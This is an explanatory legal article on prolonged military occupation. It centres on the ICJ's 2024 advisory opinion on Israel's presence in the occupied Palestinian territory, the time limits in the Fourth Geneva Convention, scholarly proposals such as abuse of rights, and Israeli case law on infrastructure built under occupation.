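# Prolonged occupation and the 2024 ICJ advisory opinion: when does control without an end date become unlawful?

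## What is an occupation, and why is it meant to be temporary?

Military occupation is a State's effective control over territory that is not its own, without the consent of the rightful sovereign. The State in control, called the occupying power, has duties towards the people who live in the territory and limited powers over them. International law treats its control as provisional, and it gains no title to the land. The law of occupation, which governs its conduct, is set out mainly in the Hague Regulations of 1907, annexed to a convention on land warfare, and in the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in war. Neither treaty sets a date by which an occupation must end.

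The drafters of both treaties had short occupations in mind. Some have since lasted for decades, and lawyers call these prolonged occupations, although no treaty defines the term or sets a threshold for it. The United Nations Security Council applied the term to Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory in 1980, thirteen years after that occupation began. On 19 July 2024, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, concluded that Israel's continued presence in the territory is unlawful. It did so in an advisory opinion, *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (2024), or the 2024 Opinion. The judges drew on a few older legal ideas to reach that conclusion, although the law of occupation has no time limit.

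### The test of effective control

The Geneva Conventions do not define occupation. Lawyers apply the standard in Article 42 of the Hague Regulations to the Conventions too, according to *Military occupation*, an entry in RULAC, an online database that classifies armed conflicts. Under Article 42, territory is occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". The occupation covers only the areas where that army has established its authority and can exercise it.

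The word "actually" means that a government cannot avoid the status of occupying power by denying it. In *Occupation and international humanitarian law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, says that this status depends only on the facts on the ground. It does not matter whether the Security Council approved the operation, what its aim was, or whether the government calls it a liberation or an administration. The Conventions also cover an occupation that meets no armed resistance.

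The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and policy on Occupation* defines occupation as a State's "unconsented-to effective control" over territory to which it has no sovereign title. Foreign troops who man a base at the local government's invitation are therefore not occupiers. For the same reason, an occupation can end while the troops stay, if a local government has recovered the full and free exercise of its sovereignty and agrees to their presence.

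It is harder to say how much control is enough. Ferraro (2012) calls the definition in Article 42 "somewhat vague" and not easy to apply. The ICRC describes two readings. Under the wider one, which it adopted in its 1958 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, the law of occupation binds even advancing troops in their dealings with the people they meet. Under the narrower one, which some military manuals follow, occupation begins only when the army has enough authority to carry out all the duties of an occupying power. The choice matters most in the first days of an invasion, when the narrower reading can leave civilians without some of the protections that the wider one gives them immediately.

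A similar difficulty arises when an army leaves but its government still controls the territory from outside. The International Court of Justice held in 2024 that a State must first have placed the territory under its effective control, but can then keep that control without soldiers on the ground if it can still enforce its authority, for instance by sending troops back within a reasonable time. A State that has withdrawn may therefore still have duties under the law of occupation if it continues to exercise parts of the local government's authority, and those duties grow or shrink with its degree of control.

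### Why control without title has to be provisional

Occupation can be lawful only if it never becomes ownership. If an occupying power had a right to stay for as long as it liked, it could lawfully and permanently hold land it had taken by force. That would be conquest, which the United Nations Charter rules out through its prohibition on the use of force. The Security Council applied this principle to the Middle East in resolution 242 of November 1967, which emphasised "the inadmissibility of acquisition of territory by war".

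The International Court of Justice based its analysis on the principle that an occupying power's authority rests on the assumption that occupation is a temporary response to military necessity and cannot transfer sovereignty. This applies however the occupation came about, including when the occupying State was defending itself. Winning a defensive war may explain why a State's army is in foreign territory, but it does not give the State sovereignty over that territory.

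An occupation is meant to be temporary in the kind of authority it gives as well as in how long it lasts. Article 55 of the Hague Regulations makes the occupying power only the administrator and usufructuary of public buildings, land and forests. A usufructuary may use another's property and take what it yields, but must preserve the property itself for the owner. An occupying power can therefore take the timber that a State forest produces in a season, within the needs of the occupation, but cannot strip the forest or sell the land.

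Article 43 of the Hague Regulations applies the same idea to government. The occupying power must restore and ensure public order as far as possible, and must respect the laws in force unless absolutely prevented. Scholars call this the conservationist principle, meaning that the occupier should leave the territory's laws and institutions broadly as it found them, ready for the lawful government's return.

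Four provisions of the Fourth Geneva Convention fill in the detail:

- Article 47, in the text that the United Nations publishes, preserves the Convention's benefits for the inhabitants whatever happens to their institutions, whatever their local authorities agree with the occupying power, and even if that power annexes the territory.
- Article 49, in its sixth paragraph, forbids the occupying power to "deport or transfer parts of its own civilian population into the territory it occupies".
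- Article 54 forbids it to alter the status of public officials or judges.
- Article 64 keeps the existing penal laws in force, with narrow exceptions, and allows the occupying power to add only such provisions as are essential for purposes like security and orderly government.

Articles 49, 54 and 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention restrict an occupying power's ability to do things that a government ordinarily does in its own country, such as encouraging its citizens to settle where it wants them, replacing officials and rewriting the criminal code. An army needs these powers mainly if it plans to stay. Article 47 applies when the occupying power acts as if it owned the territory anyway. Some lawyers read a ban on annexation into that article, but its wording only protects people, and the ban has a firmer basis in the rules on the use of force.

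Article 6(3) of the 1949 Fourth Geneva Convention assumes that an occupation will be short, with local authorities largely governing again within a year of the end of military operations.

### Two bodies of law

International lawyers apply two separate bodies of rules to an army abroad. *Jus ad bellum*, whose main source is the UN Charter, governs whether a State may use force at all, including by staying in foreign territory. *Jus in bello*, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct during war and occupation, and it includes the law of occupation.

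A State that invades its neighbour's border province without any claim of self-defence plainly breaches *jus ad bellum*. If its soldiers leave the judges in their posts, keep the hospitals supplied and drive nobody out, the army has so far complied with *jus in bello*, but the invasion is still unlawful. If the neighbour had instead attacked first and the province had fallen during a lawful defence, the army would have the same duties towards the judges, the hospitals and the residents.

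The ICRC holds that the law of occupation applies whether or not the occupation is lawful, and leaves lawfulness to the UN Charter and *jus ad bellum*. The reason for this separation is practical. Every government at war believes, or claims, that its cause is just, so if the protection of civilians depended on which side was right, each army would conclude that the limits applied only to the other.

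The rules of *jus in bello* rest on the premise that occupation is temporary, but on the usual view they do not determine whether the occupying army may be there at all. Much of the dispute over prolonged occupation comes from this mismatch.

### Annexation and self-determination

The conservationist principle exists to prevent annexation. In the context of an occupation, the International Court of Justice defines annexation as the occupying power's forcible acquisition of the occupied territory, meaning the integration of that territory into its own. Annexation presupposes an intent to exercise permanent control. A State may show that intent through a formal act, such as a statute, or through its conduct on the ground without any declaration.

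On this definition, an occupying power and an annexing one may look alike on any given day, since both patrol the roads and issue permits. They differ in what they intend to do with the territory. Evidence of that intention, and how long a State has acted on it, can therefore matter a great deal in a legal argument about occupation.

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status and to pursue its economic, social and cultural development. The older rules on occupation are based on a war between two States, after which the occupier leaves and the previous government returns. If that government had a doubtful claim to the territory, or has since given up its claim, then under this model there is no government to return. The right to self-determination still applies, because it belongs to the people living under the occupation and does not depend on the previous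 ruler's title. The General Assembly, the UN organ in which every member State has a vote, recognised in 1974 that the Palestinian people has this right.

### What an advisory opinion is

The International Court of Justice decides disputes between States that have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgments bind the parties. It also gives advisory opinions on legal questions to UN organs authorized to request them, including the General Assembly. The Court has said, and repeated in its 2024 Opinion, that advisory opinions give the requesting organs "the elements of law necessary for them in their action".

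An advisory opinion is not binding, because the proceeding has no parties. States may submit written statements and argue at the hearings, but none of them is a defendant, and the Court gives its answer to the organ that asked the question. For the same reason, the Court could take up a matter that Israel did not want before it. The General Assembly requested the opinion in resolution 77/247 of 30 December 2022, which Israel voted against. Some participants argued that the Assembly was really asking for a ruling on a bilateral dispute to which one side had not consented. The judges replied that the question of Palestine had been before the Assembly since 1947 and was never a matter for the two sides alone. They found no compelling reason to refuse the request.

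The rules that the Court interprets are binding on Israel. It is a party to the Fourth Geneva Convention, and the Hague Regulations bind it as customary law, the unwritten law that develops from the general practice of States. A State that disregards an advisory opinion breaks no duty to obey the Court, but if the Court has read the law correctly, that State is still breaking the law. Advisory opinions do little to compel compliance. In the Wall Opinion of 9 July 2004, for example, the Court found that the wall Israel was building in the occupied territory was contrary to international law, but Israel continued to build it.

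### The territory from 1967 to 2005

Britain governed Palestine after the First World War under a mandate from the League of Nations. In 1947 the UN General Assembly recommended partitioning Palestine into an Arab and a Jewish State. War followed Israel's declaration of independence in May 1948. The armistice agreements of 1949 separated the armies along what became known as the Green Line. Beyond it, Jordan held the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and Egypt held the Gaza Strip.

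Israel captured the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Gaza Strip in the Six-Day War of June 1967. It also took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt, which it later returned, and the Golan Heights from Syria, but the questions the General Assembly sent to the Court in 2022 concern only the Palestinian territory. From the start, Israel treated East Jerusalem differently from the rest by applying its own law there. It also began building settlements for its citizens in the land it had taken.

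The next large change came with the Oslo Accords, which Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed in 1993 and 1995. The second accord divided the West Bank into three zones. In Area A, Palestinian authorities took over civil affairs and internal policing. In Area B, they took over civil affairs, while Israel kept main responsibility for security. Area C, more than 60 per cent of the West Bank, stayed under exclusive Israeli administration. The International Court of Justice describes the transfers in Areas A and B as limited and partial, and says Israel retained significant control over security.

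In 2005 Israel withdrew its army from Gaza and removed the 21 settlements there and four in the northern West Bank. Israel holds that this ended its occupation of Gaza. UN commissions of inquiry, however, recorded that Israel still controlled the airspace and coastal waters, most movement across the borders, and the population registry, in which residents had to be listed to get an identity card. On this evidence the International Court of Justice concluded that the withdrawal had not entirely released Israel from its obligations, which remained in proportion to the control it kept.

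Israel's government describes the West Bank as "disputed" territory. The argument goes back to Yehuda Zvi Blum, an Israeli law professor and diplomat, who argued in 1968 that no State had a better title to the land than Israel. Jordan had annexed the West Bank in 1950, but hardly any government recognised the annexation. Supporters of the Israeli position add that the Fourth Geneva Convention covers only occupied territory "of a High Contracting Party", meaning a State that has joined the treaty, and that the West Bank belonged to no such State. In 2012 a committee appointed by the Israeli cabinet concluded that the classical law of occupation could not apply there.

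The Security Council, the General Assembly and the International Court of Justice all regard the West Bank as occupied. In the Wall Opinion, the Court rejected the treaty argument. It held that the Convention applies to any armed conflict between two of its parties, which Israel and Jordan both were in 1967, and that the phrase about a party's territory extends this rule to occupations that meet no resistance, without otherwise limiting it. This reading fits the treaty's purpose of protecting people, since a flaw in Jordan's title to the land is a poor reason to give residents fewer rights.

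In its 2004 ruling on the wall, Israel's own Supreme Court also said that Israel holds the West Bank in "belligerent occupation", the technical term for occupation by a hostile army. In 2005 it treated both the West Bank and Gaza as land seized in war that was not part of Israel. There is no such agreement about East Jerusalem. The Security Council declared in 1971 that Israel's measures to change the city's status were "totally invalid", but Israel told the United Nations in 1990 that no part of Jerusalem is occupied territory.

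## Does the law of occupation set a time limit?

By July 2024 Israel's occupation had lasted more than 57 years. The law of occupation contains only one time limit, in Article 6(3) of the Fourth Geneva Convention, and it applies to the occupying power's duties, not to how long it may stay. One year after "the general close of military operations", an occupying power that still governs the territory must comply with only 43 of the Convention's 159 articles.

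The shortened list keeps Articles 47 (annexation), 49 (settlers) and 64 (penal laws) but drops Article 54 (judges and officials). It also drops the duties to help keep children's institutions working (Article 50), to ensure food and medical supplies (Article 55) and to maintain hospitals and public health (Article 56).

The drafters made these omissions because they assumed that local authorities would soon be governing again. They had in mind the Allied occupations of Germany and Japan, where local authorities were resuming government while foreign troops remained. But Bulgaria's delegate warned that "considerable time might elapse" before an occupation ended, and wanted the whole Convention to apply for as long as the conditions for its application existed.

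His view prevailed in 1977, when States adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 3(b), the Conventions and the Protocol apply in occupied territory until the occupation ends. The drafters recognised that the one-year rule did not suit the occupations of their time. Cyprus's delegate argued that people under a foreign army would want the law's protection "until their plight is ended". Israel has not joined the Protocol, so Article 3(b) binds it only if the rule has become customary law.

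### Counting from 1967

In the Wall Opinion, the Court counted the year from the end of the military operations that had led to the occupation. The Six-Day War ended on 10 June 1967, so on this reading only the shortened list of articles applied from June 1968. For the 36 years between then and the Wall Opinion, Israel would have had no duty under the Convention to secure the residents' food supply or hospitals, although it governed them for most of that time. The reading made little difference to the outcome in 2004, because the list includes Article 49 and the other Convention articles the Court relied on.

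Critics objected to the starting date of the one-year period. Article 6(3) refers to the *general* close of military operations, which lawyers take to mean the end of both active hostilities and warlike military movements. Israel and Egypt fought again in October 1973, and Israel signed peace treaties with Egypt only in 1979 and with Jordan in 1994. If those treaties marked the general close, the year would have ended in 1980 on the Egyptian front and in 1995 on the Jordanian front.

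The rule was also hard to defend because residents would lose protections as the occupation grew longer, even if they still depended on the occupying power for water and medicine. Some scholars argued that Article 3(b) had replaced the older rule as customary law, or that Article 6(3) had lapsed through disuse. The disuse argument became harder to sustain when several States relied on Article 6(3) in the proceedings that led to the 2024 Opinion.

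In 2024, the International Court of Justice kept the Fourth Geneva Convention's one-year limit but removed most of its effect. Using the records of the 1949 conference, the Court interpreted the limit in light of the drafters' assumption that local authorities would be governing again within a year after military operations closed. If they are not, the Court concluded, all the occupying power's obligations under the Convention remain in force. The Court added that the Hague Regulations contain no time limit on an occupying power's obligations.

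This reading protects residents better than the 2004 one, but it is hard to reconcile with the treaty's wording. Article 6(3) applies the shortened list "to the extent that" the occupying power exercises the functions of government. The drafters therefore foresaw an occupying power that still governed after a year, and they reduced its duties anyway. On the Court's reading, the list seems to matter only where local authorities have taken back most government functions and the occupying power keeps the rest. The Court relied on the Convention's object and purpose, reasoning that any other result would take protection away from people still under occupation.

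The ICRC went further in October 2025, when it published a new Commentary on the Convention. Henckaerts (2025), in *Protecting civilians in good faith*, describes five years of research and consultation behind it. In the Commentary, the ICRC states that occupation law applies in full until the occupation ends, without the limits in Article 6(3). It also questions whether the one-year period can normally begin at all. An occupation rests on military dominance even when the territory is quiet, so in principle there is no general close of military operations until the occupation ends. The Commentary does not bind States, but on this point it is consistent with the Court's result and with Article 3(b).

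All these readings concern the occupying power's duties to the residents. Even if the Court was right in 2004 and some of Israel's duties expired in June 1968, that did not make the presence of its soldiers any more or less lawful.

### The claim that duration alone makes an occupation illegal

Djanaralieva (2026, *Leiden Journal of International Law*) counts twelve States that argued in their submissions to the Court that the length of the occupation in itself breached *jus in bello*. The proceedings had 59 participants, according to a joint opinion by Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024).

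The twelve States treated temporariness as a rule that an occupying power can break, whereas the usual view is that it is an assumption that explains the content of the rules. Bolivia listed "temporality" among the principles of the law of occupation that Israel had violated. Namibia argued that occupation is legally meant to be a temporary measure immediately after military operations, so a prolonged or permanent occupation breaches the law. Kuwait said that the occupation was not of minimal duration and that the facts showed an intention to make it permanent. The Maldives argued that the occupation had not been temporary and that Israel did not contemplate any end to it.

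Kuwait and the Maldives relied on Israel's intentions as well as on the length of the occupation. If two armies have each held a province for twenty years, but one government is negotiating a withdrawal and the other plans to keep the land, an argument about intention counts only against the second. The ban on acquiring territory by force, which belongs to *jus ad bellum* (the law on the use of force), already forbids that plan. Namibia called the occupation "a de facto annexation in all but name" and argued most of its case under the rules on the use of force.

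The twelve States also had little support in the treaty text. Only a few named a specific provision, mainly Article 6(3) or Article 47, and several relied on a 2017 report by the UN special rapporteur Michael Lynk, which drew on a 2005 article by Orna Ben-Naftali, Aeyal Gross and Keren Michaeli. The drafting history of Article 47 weakens their position. In 1949 Monaco's delegate objected that a reference to annexation in the article "might throw doubt on the legality of the occupation". The conference kept the reference to protect the residents. The Convention covers people in the hands of a power of which they are not nationals, and the drafters feared that an annexing State would treat the residents as its own nationals and so deny them the Convention's protection.

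The negotiations of the 1970s also suggest that the law of occupation sets no time limit. Israel's occupation was about ten years old when States adopted Additional Protocol I, so the drafters knew that occupations could last for years. They extended the occupying power's duties to the end of the occupation and set no date by which it had to leave.

Chile, Ireland, Switzerland and the United States defended the usual view before the Court. Chile argued that humanitarian law exists to limit the effects of armed conflict, and that under that law "there are no legal or illegal occupations". Ireland said that humanitarian law recognises that occupations occur and regulates the occupying power's conduct, but does not classify the occupation as lawful or unlawful. The United States argued that an occupation's status under humanitarian law depends only on the fact of occupation. Switzerland told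 the Court that no provision of humanitarian law prohibits a prolonged occupation.

A State can accept that the law of occupation sets no time limit and still condemn an occupation under the UN Charter. Algeria accused Israel of abusing its limited authority, but accepted that humanitarian law sets no end date for an occupation and that international practice identifies no precise moment at which an occupation becomes illegal.

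### Judge Yusuf's version, and the Court's answer

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, Abdulqawi Ahmed Yusuf (2024) argued for illegality under *jus in bello*. He agreed with the Court that Israel's presence was unlawful, but thought its "excessively prolonged" character was a separate and additional ground.

According to Yusuf, the rules on belligerent occupation that European lawyers developed in the nineteenth century covered wars among the States that called themselves civilised. An occupier had to return such a State's land soon after the fighting ended. The rules did not cover colonial occupation outside Europe, which could go on indefinitely. Yusuf argues that the UN Charter and decolonisation abolished the colonial category, leaving temporary belligerent occupation as the only kind that international law recognises. In his view, an indefinite occupation is therefore unlawful because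 it has taken on the character of colonial occupation or conquest.

He concedes that the law of occupation sets no precise time limit, but argues that its rules would lose their meaning if an occupation could go on indefinitely, because they require the occupying power to hold the territory in a kind of trust until the rightful sovereign recovers control. He concludes that an occupation is unlawful once it has changed the characteristics of belligerent occupation and separated itself from the rules that govern it. As evidence, he cites Israel's transfer of settlers, its confiscation of land, the extension of its domestic law and its repeated denial that the Fourth Geneva Convention applies.

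Yusuf explains better than most of the States why it matters that an occupation is temporary, but he gives no test for when a prolonged occupation becomes excessively prolonged. Much of his evidence also concerns conduct that would have been unlawful in the first year, such as the transfer of settlers, so it is hard to tell how much of the illegality comes from duration. The bans on conquest and colonial rule come from the Charter and the right to self-determination, so a judge could accept all of his history and still conclude that those rules, rather than *jus in bello*, make the occupation unlawful.

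The International Court of Justice held that the length of an occupation "does not in itself change its legal status under international humanitarian law". Whether the occupying power may be in the territory depends on other rules, namely the prohibition of the threat or use of force, including the acquisition of territory by such means, and the right to self-determination. The Court added that a long occupation may affect whether a continued presence is justified under those rules.

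Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu rejected the Court's conclusion that Israel's presence is unlawful, but they agreed with the Court about the effect of duration. They wrote in their joint opinion that 57 years is exceptionally long, with few historical parallels, but that the passage of time alone cannot make an occupation illegal "regardless of its duration".

Treating temporariness as a condition of the law of occupation also carries a practical danger. Georges Abi-Saab and Marcelo Cohen argue that once an occupation stops being temporary, human rights law and self-determination must replace the rules of military occupation. Djanaralieva warns that this could help the occupying power entrench itself. Under the law of occupation, for example, local defendants go before military courts. Civilian courts would normally be preferable under human rights law, but bringing residents before the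 occupying power's own civilian courts would extend its domestic legal system into the territory. Marco Sassòli, a specialist in humanitarian law, has said such a substitution could be "tantamount to an annexation".

The decisions of Israel's High Court give another reason for caution. Gross studied them and found that human rights arguments had not given people under occupation better protection. Because human rights belong to everyone, the judges could invoke the rights of settlers and other Israelis to justify limiting Palestinians' rights. The law of occupation is harder to use this way because it treats the occupying power as an outsider without title to the land.

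### Abuse of rights as a middle position

Djanaralieva proposes using the idea of abuse of rights to address the complaint about duration without reading a time limit into the law. Under this idea, a State may not use a right or power in a way, or for a purpose, that does not match the reason the State has it. When the fault lies in the purpose, lawyers call it *détournement de pouvoir*, or misuse of power, a concept from national administrative law. For example, a mayor who has the power to close streets for repairs misuses it if he closes one to ruin a rival's shop, even if the order is otherwise in proper form.

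An occupying power is a temporary administrator, so it is natural to compare it to a public official. The Belgian jurist Charles De Visscher applied this comparison to Germany's occupation during the First World War. He distinguished between an occupier that exceeds its powers and one that uses them for purposes outside its task, such as pursuing political aims under cover of administrative measures. Djanaralieva finds a later example in the Beit El-Toubas case, in which Israel's Supreme Court approved the requisition of private Palestinian land for civilian settlements. The authorities justified the requisition by military need, and the Court relied on Articles 43 (public order) and 52 (requisitions for an army's needs) of the Hague Regulations.

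Pakistan said that Israel had abused its liberties as an occupying power to serve its own interests. Syria called the prolonged occupation an "excuse" for annexation, and Bolivia called it a "pretext".

Djanaralieva argues that the abuse removes the legal justification for particular acts but does not change the occupation's status under *jus in bello*. For example, Article 78 of the Fourth Geneva Convention lets an occupying power intern residents for imperative reasons of security. If it uses this power to weaken opposition to annexation, it may still formally comply with Article 78, but it could no longer cite the article in answer to a claim under human rights law, and the internment might then count as arbitrary detention. Similarly, an occupying power that draws income from public land under the rules of usufruct could not cite those rules in answer to a charge that it is violating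 self-determination.

The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in another case in 2024, in which Ukraine accused Russia of misusing the Genocide Convention to justify its military action. The Court accepted that if a State invokes a treaty abusively, judges will dismiss the arguments it bases on that treaty, but held that the abusive invocation does not by itself breach the treaty. It did not find at that stage that Russia had committed such an abuse. The case did not concern occupation, but it supports the kind of consequence Djanaralieva has in mind.

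Some lawyers doubt that abuse of rights exists in international law, and courts that accept it tend to apply it only in exceptional circumstances. Djanaralieva treats it as a general principle of law, which judges can use when no treaty or customary rule settles a question. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, gave the doctrine some support in a dispute between France and Switzerland over customs-free zones. It held that France could police its border but could not use the police cordon as a disguised customs barrier.

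It is harder to say whether the proposal adds anything when the occupation is already unlawful under *jus ad bellum*. The League of Arab States told the Court that nothing the occupying power does in such a case has a valid legal basis, even if it complies with the law of occupation. Security Council resolution 687 of 1991 is a partial precedent. It made Iraq liable for any direct loss resulting from its invasion and occupation of Kuwait, including loss from acts that humanitarian law allowed. Lawyers disagree about whether that liability reflects a general rule or only the Council's decision. Djanaralieva replies that the League's argument requires proof that the occupying State is an aggressor, which is often in dispute. The abuse argument would work even if the occupation were lawful under *jus ad bellum*.

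The proposal is less clear about whether abuse removes the occupying power's authority only for the abusive measure or for all its security measures. If a court examines each measure separately, the occupying power can still intern someone who is planning a bombing and loses that authority only where the security reason is a pretext. Existing rules already cover much of this, since a false claim of necessity fails under Article 78 itself. If abuse instead affects its authority as a whole, the occupying power could lose the legal basis for genuine security measures too, even though Article 43 of the Hague Regulations would still oblige it to keep public order. Djanaralieva describes misuse at both levels and does not fully resolve this difficulty.

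The Court used similar language in the 2024 Opinion but drew a different conclusion from it. It held that Israel's "sustained abuse" of its position as an occupying power made its presence itself unlawful under the Charter and the right to self-determination. Djanaralieva's proposal would therefore matter most in a different kind of case, in which an occupation still meets the conditions of self-defence but the occupying power uses its security powers to clear land for its own citizens.

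## Does a long occupation give the occupying power more authority or less?

The conservationist principle works well enough for a year or two. After fifteen years the population has grown, the roads are too narrow for the traffic, and the labour law may no longer fit the way people earn a living. Residents are left with arrangements that suited an earlier generation if the occupying power changes nothing. But an occupying power that may change whatever it considers out of date governs much as a sovereign would, and has more reasons to stay.

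Adam Roberts, a British scholar of international relations, examined this problem in a 1990 article on the territories Israel had held since 1967. He treated an occupation as prolonged if it had lasted more than five years and had continued into a period that at least resembled peacetime. He pointed out that some decisions, such as those about roads, water, electricity and universities, cannot wait indefinitely for a peace treaty, even if they change the territory permanently. But he also listed a conflict of nationality and interest between the inhabitants and those in power among the classic features of occupation. The occupying power therefore has reasons to make these decisions in its own favour.

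The scholar Richard Falk proposed a new convention for prolonged occupations in 1988. Roberts was wary of putting them in a separate legal category, since an occupying power could use the label to escape inconvenient rules. He preferred to keep the existing law and supplement it with human rights agreements. The legal scholars Deeik and Khalil, writing about the same territories some three decades later, share his worry about the label. They call "prolonged occupation" a dangerous justification for Israel's long presence, but they also argue that preserving the status quo leaves the population in limbo.

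### The Israeli case law on duration

Residents of the occupied territory can petition Israel's Supreme Court against the army, so the court had to consider early on how an occupation's length affects the army's authority. Its fullest treatment of the question is *Jam'iat Iscan Al-Ma’almoun Al-Tha’auniya Al-Mahduda Al-Mauliya v. Commander of the IDF Forces* (1983), usually shortened to Jami'at Iscan. Justice Aharon Barak, who wrote the judgment, relied on four earlier cases.

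In the first case, Justice Sussman wrote that a long occupation may even oblige the occupying power to change some laws, because the law has to keep up with a society's changing needs. The second case concerned Hebron's unreliable electricity supply. The army wanted to connect the city to a network outside the West Bank, and a lawyer objected that a power line would make a lasting change. Justice Landau replied that there was no reasonable way to meet the city's existing needs without such an investment. He added that nobody knew how long the occupation would last, and that a final settlement could deal with the line, for instance through a purchase.

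The third case, about the Jerusalem District Electricity Company, produced a more cautious rule. Justice Yitzhak Kahan wrote that the army should generally not start changes with far-reaching effects that would outlast the occupation, unless they benefited the residents. He added that temporariness is relative, since the occupation had by then lasted almost fourteen years. In the fourth case, on taxation, Justice Shamgar went further, writing that the time element affects "the scope of the powers" for both the army's needs and the territory's.

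### Jami'at Iscan: the teachers' land and the highway

The petitioner was a cooperative that wanted to build homes for its members, teachers living in the West Bank. It had bought land near the Atarot industrial zone, and the members had applied individually for building permits under the Jordanian planning law, which was still in force, and received them. When the planning authorities realised that a whole neighbourhood was going up, they froze the permits, and in July 1979 they cancelled them. In May 1980 they also rejected the cooperative's plan for the neighbourhood, partly because they intended to build a highway interchange there. The cooperative challenged these decisions and lost.

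The cooperative then objected to the road scheme itself. The interchange would join two highways, one from Ben-Shemen, inside Israel, to Atarot and the other linking Ramallah, Jerusalem and Bethlehem. It would have three levels and be up to 300 metres wide. The authorities would expropriate part of the cooperative's land, with compensation, and forbid building on another part. The scheme included widening what is now Road 443, according to HaMoked's *Jam'iat Iscan Al-Ma’almoun v. IDF Commander in the Judea and Samaria Area* (1983), a summary of the case by an Israeli human rights organisation.

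The cooperative argued that the scheme served Israel's traffic, and that the military government was following an Israeli initiative without using its own judgment. It added that the scheme would be unlawful even if it did serve the West Bank, because a temporary government could maintain what it had found but not build something designed to remain after it left.

The State answered that the West Bank had 5,000 cars in 1970 and 30,000 in 1983, and that the number of labourers travelling to work in Israel had risen from 14,700 to 44,300 over the same period. Its lawyers conceded that the roads would also serve Israelis and that Israel would pay part of the cost. But they said that a military government that kept an outdated road system after fifteen years would deserve to be accused of freezing the territory's development.

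Barak began by saying that a military commander may consider the army's security needs in the territory and the needs of its residents. The commander may not consider his own country's national, economic or social interests, except where they affect those needs. A road system planned simply as a "service road" for Israel would therefore have been unlawful, and the State did not dispute this point of law.

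Barak then asked how far the military government could go for the residents' sake. Its basic authority comes from Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, which in the French text covers public order and "la vie publique", or public life. Barak read this as a duty of good government, measured by the standards of a modern country rather than those of the nineteenth century, when governments left most of the economy alone. He weighed this duty against the fact that a military government is temporary, is not sovereign and was not elected by the people it governs.

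Barak derived a test from these two considerations. The military government may make lasting investments in infrastructure if they benefit the local population and do not substantially change the territory's fundamental institutions. For example, it may build roads that will outlast it, but it may not sell government land, and it may remodel the courts only in extreme cases, such as when they violate basic justice. In his view, the military government could choose any policy that met the minimum any proper government owes the residents and stayed within the limits of a temporary one.

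Barak wrote that military needs come first in a short occupation, but that the population's needs gain weight as the occupation lengthens. A new tax might therefore be improper at the beginning but proper later.

On 28 December 1983 the three judges unanimously rejected the petition. They held that a reasonable planning committee could have adopted the scheme, and that neither the permanence of the roads nor the cooperation with Israel made it unlawful. They found the expropriation lawful because it followed local law, served the residents and came with compensation.

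### How much the purpose test restrains an army

Barak's test rules out any project that the army undertakes for its own country's economy, but applying it depends on evidence of the army's purpose, most of which the army holds. The Supreme Court of Israel accepted the State's account because the teachers' cooperative had produced nothing to cast doubt on it, though the cooperative could hardly have obtained records of the planners' internal discussions.

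In an earlier case about another road in the West Bank, the State had told the court that the road network as a whole also served to move troops in wartime. This time its affidavit did not mention any military purpose, an omission Barak called "baffling". He decided the case as if there were no military purpose, because that assumption was less favourable to the State. Even so, the court accepted officials' statement that the road was for the residents, despite the different account they had given an earlier panel of the same network.

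The test also does little to limit projects that serve mixed purposes. Almost any highway between Ramallah and Jerusalem helps some residents, so an army can usually identify a local benefit even if its own country gains far more.

A road can also stop providing the benefit that justified it. During the second Palestinian uprising, in the early 2000s, the Israeli army closed Road 443 to Palestinian vehicles after attacks on Israeli drivers. In December 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the commander had no authority to impose such a sweeping ban, which had turned the road into a route for Israeli traffic. The rule against service roads therefore had some effect, but only after several years.

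Roberts had heard similar complaints two decades earlier. Many of the residents he spoke to in 1983 and 1988 welcomed the right to petition the Supreme Court and said it had led to a few out-of-court settlements. But they thought it had achieved very little overall, and they criticised the judges for accepting "security" too readily as a justification.

### Who decides what the residents need?

The experts the ICRC consulted on the law of occupation largely shared Barak's starting point. Most wanted the rules read flexibly when an occupation persists, because social and economic decisions cannot be put off indefinitely. One expert cited highways and the electricity network in the Palestinian territory as examples. The experts all agreed that the welfare of the local population should guide the occupying power, alongside its own security. It should not use the territory's assets to benefit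 its own population or economy.

The experts differed over how much of the conservationist principle survives. Two thought it was weakening because it assumed short occupations and governments that rarely intervened in the economy. Another wanted to keep it as the general rule and treat prolonged occupation as an exception that could permit measures otherwise forbidden. But they broadly agreed that a long occupation does not entitle the occupying power to remodel the territory's institutions. The occupying power may promote economic development, for instance, but may not introduce a completely different kind of economy.

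Aeyal Gross, who criticises the Israeli judges' human rights reasoning on similar grounds, and others object that flexibility serves the occupying power. The objection has considerable force. Residents need a new road system after fifteen years partly because the army has not left, so a flexible reading lets the occupying power gain authority from its own delay. The new infrastructure may then connect the territory more closely to the occupying State and make settlements easier to build and supply. One of the ICRC's experts also warned that an occupying power could abuse the idea of the population's welfare, and the group noted that occupying powers usually consider their own changes lawful.

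A strict reading, however, mostly hurts the residents. If the army had not been allowed to connect Hebron to a better electricity network, its residents would have had the power cuts. The threat of such hardship is also unlikely to make a government withdraw, since its own citizens would not suffer it. This is a good reason to keep some flexibility but to have someone other than the occupying power decide, at least in part, what counts as a benefit.

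The experts discussed several ways to judge whether a measure was meant for the residents' welfare. One proposed comparing each measure with the law in the occupying power's own country. If its own citizens had no equivalent, the measure was probably not meant for the residents' welfare. Others replied that a law can suit one population and harm another, and that an occupying power could use the comparison in bad faith. The comparison also couldn't show whether a highway was meant for the residents, since nearly every State builds highways for its own citizens.

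Consulting the residents is a more promising idea. Some experts argued that the longer an occupation lasts, the more the occupying power should consult the population, except on security matters. A few would have made the residents' consent the only test of whether a measure was for their benefit. One suggested a representative body, and another pointed out that the Fourth Geneva Convention already provides for something similar on a small scale, in the committees that represent internees before the detaining authorities. In the Jami'at Iscan case, such a body could have said whether the towns around Ramallah wanted the interchange, and whether they preferred it to the teachers' houses.

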